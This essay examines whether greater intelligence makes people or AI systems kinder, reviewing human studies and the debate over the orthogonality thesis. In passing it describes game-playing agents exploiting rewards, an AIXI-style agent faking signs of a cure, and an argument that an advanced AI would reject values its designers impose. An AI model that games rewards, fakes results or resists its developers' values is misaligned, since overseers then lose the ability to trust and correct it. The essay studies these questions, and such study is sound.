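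Gillioz and colleagues then tested whether very intelligent people pay special attention to emotion, using members of Mensa, a society for people whose IQ is in the top 2%. In each trial, two faces appeared on a screen for a tenth of a second, one angry or happy and the other neutral, and then a letter replaced one of them. In an earlier study of the general population, people who understood emotions well named the letter faster when it replaced the emotional face, presumably because they were already looking there. The 124 Mensa members who did this task were equally fast either way, regardless of their emotional intelligence. The researchers suggest that the members may have suppressed the distraction and treated the expressions as just more information.

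This experiment has little to do with kindness, because glancing at an angry face is very different from caring about someone. The data on the French managers are more directly relevant. Haag and colleagues measured their agreeableness, the personality trait that covers altruism, trust and cooperation, and its correlation with tested emotional intelligence was 0.01. In the American sample it was 0.17. So IQ correlates modestly with emotional skill, and emotional skill correlates weakly, or not at all, with how kind people say they are. Evidence about how intelligent people behave is therefore more useful than a chain of such correlations.

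### Crime

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an intelligence test before military service. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012), Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström matched the scores of 700,514 men with the national crime register. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime, and the association barely changed after adjusting for their parents' social position.

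The researchers also compared full brothers, who usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. Where they do, none of these can explain why one brother has a conviction and the other doesn't. The association was −0.19 across all the men and −0.10 between full brothers. Roughly half the link between low intelligence and violence therefore seems to come from things brothers have in common. The other half could be an effect of intelligence itself, or of something that differs between brothers, such as a head injury.

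The register records only convictions, which are an imperfect measure of conduct, and clever offenders may be better at not getting caught. The criminologist James Oleson, in *Criminal Genius* (2016), asked 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 which of 72 offences they had ever committed. They admitted to more offending than his comparison group did. But his volunteers were not typical of very intelligent people, and they may have been more candid than the comparison group or keener to impress him.

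More intelligent people may be better at avoiding getting caught, but that is unlikely to explain the whole Swedish result, since drunken assaults usually take little detective work to solve. Gillioz and colleagues also mention a study in which classmates regarded gifted adolescents as less aggressive and more helpful. More intelligent people are probably somewhat less violent. But the crime register leaves out nearly all the harm that people do legally, and intelligent people are more likely to end up running governments or large companies, where they have more opportunities to do such harm.

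### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments on cooperation avoid the problem of undetected offences because the researchers see every move. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied 792 people, mostly with repeated games. Their main game was the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 48 points. If both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12.

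In a single round, you earn more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But after every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and then never cooperate again. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you always defect, you can expect 50 points from the first round and 3 × 25 = 75 from the rest, for a total of 125.

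The researchers sorted players into sessions by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them the basis for the sorting. Cooperation rates were similar at first in the high-scoring and low-scoring sessions. As players went through more matches with new partners, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

Niceness doesn't seem to explain why the higher-scoring players cooperated more. Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel good, and the two groups gave similar answers. The higher-scoring players were also at least as quick to retaliate when a partner defected. The difference was that the lower-scoring players were more likely to defect after a round in which both partners had cooperated, gaining two extra points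 but ruining a profitable arrangement.

Two variations support this reading. In a game where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated equally well. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, which made future rounds worth less, cooperation was low among the brighter players too, except in one unusual session. In the follow-up paper *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos also emphasize attention and working memory over altruism and trust.

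All this makes the behaviour look like instrumental intelligence. The brighter players were better at earning points, and cooperating was the way to earn them in this game. Their partners also benefited. In sessions that mixed the two groups, players with lower intelligence scores cooperated more than they did among themselves, and their earnings caught up with everyone else's by the end.

Those players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players this in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2024), cooperation fell because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a second game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force their preferred outcome, but gave way when the payoffs were more unequal. A superintelligence would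 presumably know that the humans it dealt with were less able.

### Professional ethicists

Perhaps thinking hard about right and wrong, rather than general intelligence, makes people better. If so, professors of ethics should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects at American universities about things like voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. They checked some answers against records and sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, to see who replied.

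Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the other professors. Meat gives the clearest contrast between judgement and conduct:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

In one survey, ethicists differed from professors outside philosophy much more in their opinions about eating meat than in whether they ate it. They were three times as likely to call it wrong, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at dinner. With groups of this size, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points, so it doesn't prove that moral expertise has no effect on behavior. The participants were all highly educated, and probably all fairly intelligent, so comparing them reveals little about IQ.

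Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), used library catalogues to check which philosophy books were missing. Among fairly obscure books, borrowed mainly by professors and advanced students, ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing than other philosophy books. This is weaker evidence than the survey because nobody knows who took the books, but it doesn't suggest that ethicists behave better.

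### Scientists, Nazis and education

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a more hopeful view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He thinks somebody would normally have to work to separate intelligence from good goals completely, though he grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people now care mostly about heroin. He calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in contrast to the orthogonality thesis, because "orthogonal" means at right angles.

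One of Aaronson's two main pieces of evidence is Nazi Germany. He says the professors who became Nazis were "mostly mediocrities" who resented better scholars such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, and he names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. He describes the Second World War as a gigantic test of the orthogonality thesis, and thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people.

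The philosopher Leonard Dung restates the argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), then argues against its conclusion. More intelligent people should generally be better at reasoning and learning, so they should also be better at moral reasoning and moral learning. On this account, the great scientists recognized that Nazism was wrong by using the same ability they used in physics.

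There were more exceptions than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler from the 1920s and campaigned against what they called "Jewish physics". Aaronson also dismisses the philosopher Martin Heidegger as the sort of "philosopher" he would have expected to become a Nazi. If scholars don't count as great thinkers when they seem the type to become Nazis, then the claim that few great thinkers became Nazis is true almost by definition.

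A bigger difficulty is that many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish families. In April 1933 the government began dismissing Jewish professors, and these scientists did not need exceptional moral insight to oppose a regime that was trying to get rid of them. Their arrival in Britain and America helps explain the strength of Allied science, but it is evidence that talented people go where they are safe, not that talent makes them good. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists and mathematicians.

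Physicians are a broader sample of educated Germans than famous scientists. In *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989), the historian Michael Kater estimates that about 45% of German physicians joined the Nazi party, a far larger share than in the general population. Some surely joined to advance their careers, but that motive is a weak defence of their morals.

Most of the men at the top of the regime were intelligent too. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave a German version of a standard intelligence test to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial and published the results in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). Their average score was 128, which is higher than about 97% of people score. Hermann Göring, Hitler's deputy for much of the war, scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied Netherlands, scored 141. Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper,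 had the lowest score, 106. Hjalmar Schacht, the former economics minister, had the highest, 143, but the court acquitted him and two others. The 18 men it convicted averaged 127.

These scores show that high intelligence doesn't reliably keep people from taking part in atrocities, but they can't establish whether it makes people more or less likely to. The defendants were ministers, generals and admirals, and people in such posts probably score well in most countries, including decent ones. Neither Aaronson's sample nor Gilbert's was representative, since Aaronson chose brilliant people and then looked at their politics, and the court chose Gilbert's subjects for their crimes. A fair test would start with a cross-section of Germans tested for intelligence before 1933 and follow what each of them did.

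Aaronson also cites education as evidence. He thinks it has made people better at achieving their goals and has improved the goals themselves by widening people's sympathies, and he credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He argues that someone who accepted the orthogonality thesis in practice would have to think that teaching people makes them better only if they already have good values. In a discussion of *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, one reader was surprised that academics believe college makes students more ethical, and thought someone should test that belief.

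Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested a small part of it in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students to a class on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, then looked at what the students bought on campus. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had taken the class on meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. So moral education can change conduct a little, which gives Aaronson's view some support. But the students already had some concern for animals, or at least the capacity for it, and the teachers chose what to argue for. Teaching can also change pupils' goals for the worse, as it did in German schools in the 1930s.

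Aaronson has since moved some way towards the pessimists. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he admits that he failed to see as far ahead as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book of that name, and says that the least he can do is update his views.

### From humans to machines

Even a strong correlation among humans between intelligence and emotional ability or good behavior might not hold for machines. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling. That correlation depends on much that children share, including brains that can learn to read and schools that teach them. It doesn't extend to elephants, which have bigger feet but lack both.

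Humans share most of what produces decent behaviour. Nearly all of us are born able to grow attached to others, to feel ashamed and to be upset by someone else's pain. Psychopathic people lack much of this capacity, even when they are intelligent. A machine wouldn't necessarily have it either, although a model trained on human writing might learn some of it.

Parents, teachers and other children also spend years rewarding us for sharing and punishing us for hitting. When we grow up, the police, employers and neighbours can punish us too. Some of the link between IQ and law-abiding behaviour may arise because intelligent people are better at foreseeing these penalties and usually have more to lose. The cooperation experiments fit this explanation well, since the brighter players cooperated when defecting would hurt them later and mostly stopped when it would hurt them less. A machine that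 nobody could punish would lack that reason to behave.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. Even Streicher and Göring were only 32 points apart. Researchers have measured how behaviour changes with IQ within this narrow range, and a superintelligence would be far outside it. The trend could continue, level off or reverse, and we can't find out which by collecting more data about humans.

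Aaronson anticipates the objection that he is applying human comparisons to an alien mind. He replies that a powerful AI, like most people, may not pursue one goal single-mindedly, and that its goals might be partial or changeable. That is a fair point against the paperclip story, but a mind with many changeable goals won't necessarily have kind ones.

Ordinary people readily apply their ideas about human intelligence to machines. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine experiments on nearly 4,000 people in Britain. In a later one, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, who began with very low intelligence and became superintelligent through a breakthrough. The researchers told them to think of intelligence only as instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. Participants therefore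 had no information about what OmegaAI or Tom wanted.

They nevertheless expected both to become more moral. On a scale from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased", they predicted that OmegaAI would get better at understanding moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes and explaining its actions, which together come close to moral judgement. The effect was 1.25 standard deviations. That expectation is reasonable, but they also expected OmegaAI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, with a smaller but still large effect of 0.92. The figures for Tom were almost the same.

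In two of the other experiments, the boost in intelligence raised people's opinion of the AI's morals more than their opinion of the man's. If a shared emotional make-up and upbringing connect intelligence and morality in humans, we would expect the opposite. Myers and Everett suggest that people may think human morality is intuitive and doesn't take great intelligence, but assume that a machine would have to work out right and wrong by reasoning.

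The participants had very little information, and some may have assumed that whoever built such a capable system would also have made it safe. Myers and Everett acknowledge that today's more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety work. Participants who read about OmegaAI's leap in intelligence expected it to become more trustworthy, by 0.78 standard deviations, but also more dangerous, by 0.46.

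## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what supports it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an extremely intelligent mind could in principle want almost anything. Good arguments support it, and they show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But people often treat these arguments as evidence about which minds we are likely to build, when they only concern which minds are possible.

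### Bostrom's thesis and its root in Hume

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If intelligence is on one axis of a graph and final goals are on the other, each point represents an agent, and the thesis is that nearly all of these agents could exist. Besides the machine that wants paperclips, he imagines one that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that only wants to calculate more digits of pi.

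Such minds seem absurd to us partly because the intelligent beings we know are so alike. Bostrom points out that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains compared with the range of possible minds. Intelligent aliens would presumably have evolved too, so they might well care about food, injury or their young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

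Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is not the same as being reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

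The thesis resembles the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If you believe that the last bus leaves in two minutes, you will run only if you want to catch it. Hume called reason the slave of the passions, and thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. If Hume is right, a superintelligence that knew everything about human suffering would act to relieve it only if doing so served something it wanted.

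Bostrom's case for the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that torture is wrong, motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh that motivation. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. Whether a superintelligence could miss or ignore moral truths, if there are any, is a separate dispute.

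### Armstrong's argument, step by step

Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). In a note on the draft he posted online, he explained that he was arguing against the instinctive reply that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality. He said he would count the paper a success if it made people argue for that reply instead of assuming it.

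He concedes that the thesis is false if read literally. An agent whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. So he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and unmanageably complex goals, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

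He starts with ideal agents such as AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeker. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The model works whatever the reward is for. It would be equally good at earning rewards for signs that a disease was disappearing or for signs that the disease was spreading.

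According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, a version of AIXI can only have goals about the information it receives, such as its reward signal, and it would be hard to give it goals about the world beyond. If asked to cure a disease, it would aim for signs of a cure and might fake them. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that some possible design could pursue each goal.

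AIXI would need infinite computing power, so Armstrong turns next to agents that could exist in our universe. He imagines giving an AIXI-like being a goal, G, and asking it to design a machine that obeys our laws of physics and pursues G as well as possible. The being would put all its intelligence into the design. If it succeeded, the machine could exist even though the being itself never could.

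This comes close to assuming the conclusion. If there were some hidden reason why no physically possible mind could be both brilliant and devoted to G, even a perfect designer would fail. So the thought experiment shifts the burden of proof, and Armstrong uses it that way. He lists what someone who denies the thesis must accept about at least one goal G:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
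- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not make one.
- A human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to make one would also fail.
- A rich human society, or an alien one, could not achieve G itself, however much it wanted to.
- No training with rewards, and no course of evolution, could produce a highly efficient mind that pursued G.

Armstrong admits that the later items all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. But the item about human societies is hard to accept if G is cruel. Governments have employed thousands of capable people in secret police forces to keep a population frightened, and these forces were often very good at it. Perhaps a single mind couldn't do what an organisation can, but anyone who thinks so needs to explain why.

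The last step is to go from what could exist to what humans could build. For machines about as intelligent as we are, Armstrong begins with the variety of human goals. A digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, whether the person was a saint or a serial killer. He then extends the argument to other goals. People will fill in forms, solve equations or bomb villages if they are threatened with a gun or paid enough, without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar threat into a machine by combining a clever part whose goal is to survive with a simple part that checks progress towards G and threatens to delete the clever part. The whole machine would then pursue G.

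The thesis is harder to defend for superhuman machines, because the process that made them so intelligent might also change their goals. Some people expect all superintelligences to end up with one of a few goals, whatever their designers intended. Armstrong thinks this is very unlikely, since a designer who saw the change coming would work hard to prevent it. He also quotes an online commenter who asked how good a computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison fits narrow programs better than a mind that understands hunger, but it's fair to ask why any level of skill would make a machine charitable.

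For machines that we could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals. He doesn't claim to have proved the thesis itself for such machines.

### One predictor, two senders

Another of Armstrong's arguments is especially relevant to emotional skill. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Anyone could attach the oracle to a much simpler agent with goal G. The agent would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the action that best served G. Together, they would be a superintelligence with goal G.

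Suppose the oracle specialises in predicting feelings. A patient is waiting for an operation, and someone is about to send her one of three messages. The oracle predicts how much distress each would cause on a ten-point scale: 2 for a promise that a nurse she likes will be there when she wakes up, 5 for the time of the operation, and 9 for a description of a patient who died during the same procedure.

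A comforter and a tormentor use the same program and the same three numbers. The comforter sends the first message to keep her distress as low as possible, while the tormentor sends the third to make it as high as possible. The only difference in the software might be whether the last line picks the smallest number or the largest.

Suppose they had both started with a cruder program that predicted 6, 3 and 5 for the same messages. The comforter would have chosen the second message and caused a distress of 5, while the tormentor would have chosen the first and caused only 2.

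| | Distress caused with the crude program | Distress caused with the accurate program |
|---|---|---|
| Comforter | 5 | 2 |
| Tormentor | 2 | 9 |

Better emotional understanding makes the comforter kinder and the tormentor crueller. Côté and colleagues found something similar in Machiavellian people who knew how to manage emotions. In this example, better understanding also makes the average outcome worse, from 3.5 to 5.5, but that depends on the numbers I happened to choose.

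Most possible goals are neither kind nor cruel. A machine whose only goal was to get the patient to sign a consent form quickly might send the second message, because people sign fastest when they are a little anxious. It would use the predictions well without treating her distress as good or bad in itself.

The example assumes that the goal can be separated from the predictor. That is true of a program with a list of predictions and a rule for choosing among them, but it may not be true of every mind, because a goal can shape what a mind learns. A nurse may have become good at predicting fear because she cared about frightened people and so paid attention to them for twenty years. A tormentor could still learn the same skill by paying equally close attention for his own reasons.

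Dung finds some separation between capability and goals in present AI methods. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. They can train it to become excellent at earning almost any reward, provided that it earns the reward often enough to learn from. Some game-playing systems have become highly skilled at something pointless, such as moving in circles forever, because it scored more than playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Language models are a further complication because they first learn from human writing and might pick up human values from it.

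### Would an intelligent agent reconsider its goal?

People sometimes decide that what they have been pursuing is worthless. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence, which by definition could reason about ethics better than we can, could do the same. The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that it would have this ability, but doubts that using it would often change its goal.

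Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. Because it still wants paperclips while it decides, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result. It would make fewer if it cared about ecosystems, so it keeps its goal, for the same reason that the nurse would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to patients.

Häggström also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip within reach, unless it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, its captor will make a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips and preserve the heap forever. The machine expects more paperclips if it obeys, so it changes its goal.

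*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses such cases to separate two versions of the claim. The weaker version is that every pairing of goal and intelligence could last in some environment, and it may be true even if the stronger version, that every pairing could last in all environments, is false. A superintelligence's environment might therefore limit which goals it ended up with, but would push it towards kindness only if that environment happened to reward kindness.

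This reply to Müller and Cannon depends on the machine having a clear final goal that it uses to judge everything else. Häggström concedes that humans may not have final goals of this kind, which would explain why we change our minds about how to live. He attributes this to confusion and sees the machine's constancy as clarity. But one could equally call that constancy a design choice, and a machine that learned its goals as messily as we did might be just as open to persuasion.

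### Possible, uncorrelated and automatic

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

1. Possibility: almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.
2. Independence: among the minds we are likely to build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.
3. Effort: an intelligent machine will not have good values unless people deliberately work to give it some.

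The arguments of Bostrom and Armstrong support the possibility claim, and neither of the others follows from it. Imagine that developers build 200 AI systems, with these results:

| | Care about people | Do not care |
|---|---|---|
| 100 less capable systems | 20 | 80 |
| 100 more capable systems | 90 | 10 |

Every combination occurs, so the possibility claim is true of these systems. But the independence claim is false, because capability and caring have a correlation of about 0.70. The table doesn't settle the effort claim, because caring may have come with capability, or the developers may have worked much harder on the values of the systems they thought most dangerous. If instead half of each group cared about people, capability and caring would be uncorrelated, but a hundred systems would still care, possibly by luck.

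The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) accuses people who worry about AI of defending the modest claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible, then, without noticing, speaking as if they had shown that one is likely. The author partly blames the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small online poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible, so the confusion may be less common than the first poll suggests.

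The original papers are mostly careful. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we like, and he concludes only that we "cannot blithely assume" it will be benevolent. But he also says that a machine with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim is about likelihood, so it needs its own evidence. It also conflicts with the independence claim, since it means intelligent machines would tend towards some goals more than others.

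Other writers go further in a sentence or two. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that good goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". This follows from the thesis if "automatically" means "with certainty", but not if it means that good goals will never emerge unless somebody puts them there. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says more exactly that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

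*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also lists reasons why intelligence and good values might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want their machines to be safe for people, and this might be no harder than making them safe for paperclips. The easiest way to build a powerful mind might be to copy a human brain. Predicting social behaviour might be much harder for a machine with no sense of social responsibility. None of these reasons is certain, and none conflicts with the possibility claim. One reader compared AI to cars, which could in principle have almost any goals, but that possibility is almost no evidence about the goals cars will really have.

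In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the thesis as one small part of the case for worrying about AI, alongside arguments about what goes wrong in training and why agents with many different goals would seek power. Another commenter, Greg, said it was useful for countering the common intuition that an intelligent AI will be benevolent by default. A sceptic replied that no sane person thinks an unfriendly AI is logically impossible, so refuting that view achieves almost nothing.

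Greg has the stronger argument here. Many people may never have considered whether a cruel superintelligence is logically possible, but they still rely on intelligence to make machines good. Myers and Everett's participants knew nothing about OmegaAI's goals but still expected it to become more caring. Showing that an intelligent machine *could* fail to care is enough to remove that reassurance. Arbital also draws from the thesis the hopeful conclusion that a kind superintelligence is possible. But the thesis doesn't refute the weaker claim that a superintelligence would *probably* be kind, so the debate over that claim has to turn to how people build these systems.

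### Goals that require some intelligence

Some minds are too simple to have certain goals. A thermostat can't want world peace, because it can't represent the world or peace. Part of *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an online discussion, treats this as refuting the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals can't vary freely if some goals don't fit into a world-model that is too simple.

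This objection defeats only the version of the thesis that covers every level of intelligence. Bostrom already allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motivations, and Armstrong restricted his thesis to highly intelligent agents. The impossible agents on Bostrom's graph are unintelligent ones with complicated goals. A superintelligence could easily represent any goal a human can have.

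The objection matters for care, because to care about another being, a mind has to represent it as something that can fare well or badly, and many simple minds presumably can't. So across the range from thermostats to people, we should expect care to become more common as intelligence rises. But cruelty requires the same understanding, because a mind that can't represent suffering can't want more of it. The capacities for care and cruelty may therefore have first appeared in the same creature.

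### Beliefs and values that don't separate cleanly

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies AI risk, makes a deeper objection in *the obliqueness thesis* (2024). She doubts that real minds divide into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, as defenders of the orthogonality thesis tend to picture them. She expects intelligence to change a mind's values without making all minds agree, so she calls the relationship oblique rather than orthogonal.

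She argues against a strong form of the thesis, taken from Arbital, which holds that having an unusual goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Yudkowsky supports this by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without any special trouble, so a machine whose goal was simply to make paperclips should be able to as well.

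One of Taylor's arguments is that simple agents often have inconsistent preferences, and more intelligent agents have reason to make theirs consistent, which changes what they want. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers. A trader could keep offering her swaps until she had no pennies left.

She also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. For example, a machine might be deciding whether to tell a patient a joke. It thinks the patient is equally likely to be calm or frightened. It values the joke at 3 if the patient is calm and −4 if the patient is frightened, and it values staying quiet at 0. The expected value of joking is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−4) = −0.5, so it stays quiet. A second machine cares half as much about upsetting a frightened patient, but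 thinks the patient is twice as likely to be frightened as calm. For this machine, the expected value of joking is ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × (−2) = −⅓, so it also stays quiet. Their behaviour doesn't show us which machine cares more.

If the second machine becomes more intelligent and corrects its estimate to one half while its values stay the same, the joke is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = +0.5. The machine then starts telling jokes to frightened patients, so its conduct gets worse even though its beliefs have improved. Taylor considers this overlap between beliefs and values a weaker argument than the one about consistency. It does have a gap, because two descriptions can fit the same behaviour even if one of them explains much better how the machine works inside.

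Her argument about concepts is more persuasive. An agent has to express its goals in terms of the things it thinks exist, and intelligent agents revise their ideas about what exists. The comforter and the tormentor both had a goal about distress on a ten-point scale. A more sophisticated mind might discover that the scale combines fear, grief and shame, which don't rise and fall together. It would then have to choose what to minimise or maximise instead, and the discovery alone wouldn't determine that choice. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into new concepts.

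Humans also seem to work in this tangled way. Taylor mentions Peter Singer, whose moral reflection has changed people's values, including the ones they act on. It would be artificial to say that these people always had a fixed final goal and only learned more about how to achieve it.

All this makes the strong form of the thesis doubtful, but a reader of the essay pointed out that the weaker claim about which minds are possible seems to survive. The comforter and the tormentor would both have to rethink what they meant by distress, but neither would have to adopt the other's goal. Taylor says that obliqueness doesn't make a superintelligence morally good. She guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. The reader who defended the weaker claim guessed 60 degrees. Nobody has explained how to measure this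 angle, which is also a problem for Aaronson's "pretty large angle."

More recent critics predict which way values would move. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible but predicts that it would lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake, because they would not have to keep relating everything they learned back to making paperclips. One reader objected that ants do very well without much intelligence. The essay also concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and shut out its competitors. Even if the essay is right, the superintelligence it predicts might be completely indifferent to whether we survive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly rejects a complete separation of intelligence and values, arguing that evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and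 flourish.

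## Would a superintelligence discover moral truths and act on them?

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them. But it would reliably act on them only if moral knowledge always motivated those who had it more strongly than their other desires, and hardly any philosophers now think it does. Even a superintelligence that always did the right thing could be dangerous to us, since the right thing might not favour humans.

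### The argument from discovery

People who hope that a superintelligence would reason its way to goodness usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would find out which ones.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right is moved to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would act well.

The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) calls the core of this argument the "motivating belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis. If some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent minds hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have certain goals and can't have others. An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, makes a similar argument in six steps and concludes a little more cautiously that superintelligent agents are "likely to be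 moral".

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral values are objective and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt those values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper also argues that such an AI will reject any values its designers impose that treat it as a mere tool. If the argument works, developers may have less influence over the AI's values than they expect.

The argument would also rule out many goals. A machine that wanted to turn people into paperclips would have to outwit them, because they would try to stop it. To do that, it would have to predict their behavior, which depends partly on their morals. So it would learn about morality while making its plans, be moved by what it learned, and abandon its goal.

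This version has a gap, because to predict people the machine needs to know what they think is right, not what is right. A historian doesn't have to believe in God to say when medieval monks would have got up to pray. A machine that was already too powerful to stop also wouldn't need to predict people very well.

### The amoralist

The argument's first premise is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If it is false, a superintelligence might still form moral opinions, but there would be no independent truth for them to match. The third premise is motivational internalism, the view that making a moral judgment motivates one to act on it. Without this premise, a superintelligence could discover moral truths and have no motivation to act on them.

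Philosophers explain why with a character called the amoralist, who knows what is right but does not care. The fraudster on the hospital ward would be an amoralist if he sincerely believed that robbing the patient was wrong but had no motivation to stop. Some psychopathic people may be real examples. If amoralists are possible, a superintelligence could be one, knowing ethics perfectly without that knowledge affecting what it does.

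Internalists say that no one can sincerely make a moral judgment and remain completely unmoved by it, leaving aside irrationality, depression and weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), they think that people who seem to do so either don't understand moral words or don't mean them. For example, a criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that it is what the judge calls wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this using the word in an "inverted commas" sense.

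The best evidence for internalism is how dependably people's motives follow their moral opinions. The philosopher Michael Smith argues from cases like that of a woman who has been joining protests outside an abortion clinic when a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop going. If moral judgements motivate by their nature, her change of opinion is enough to explain why.

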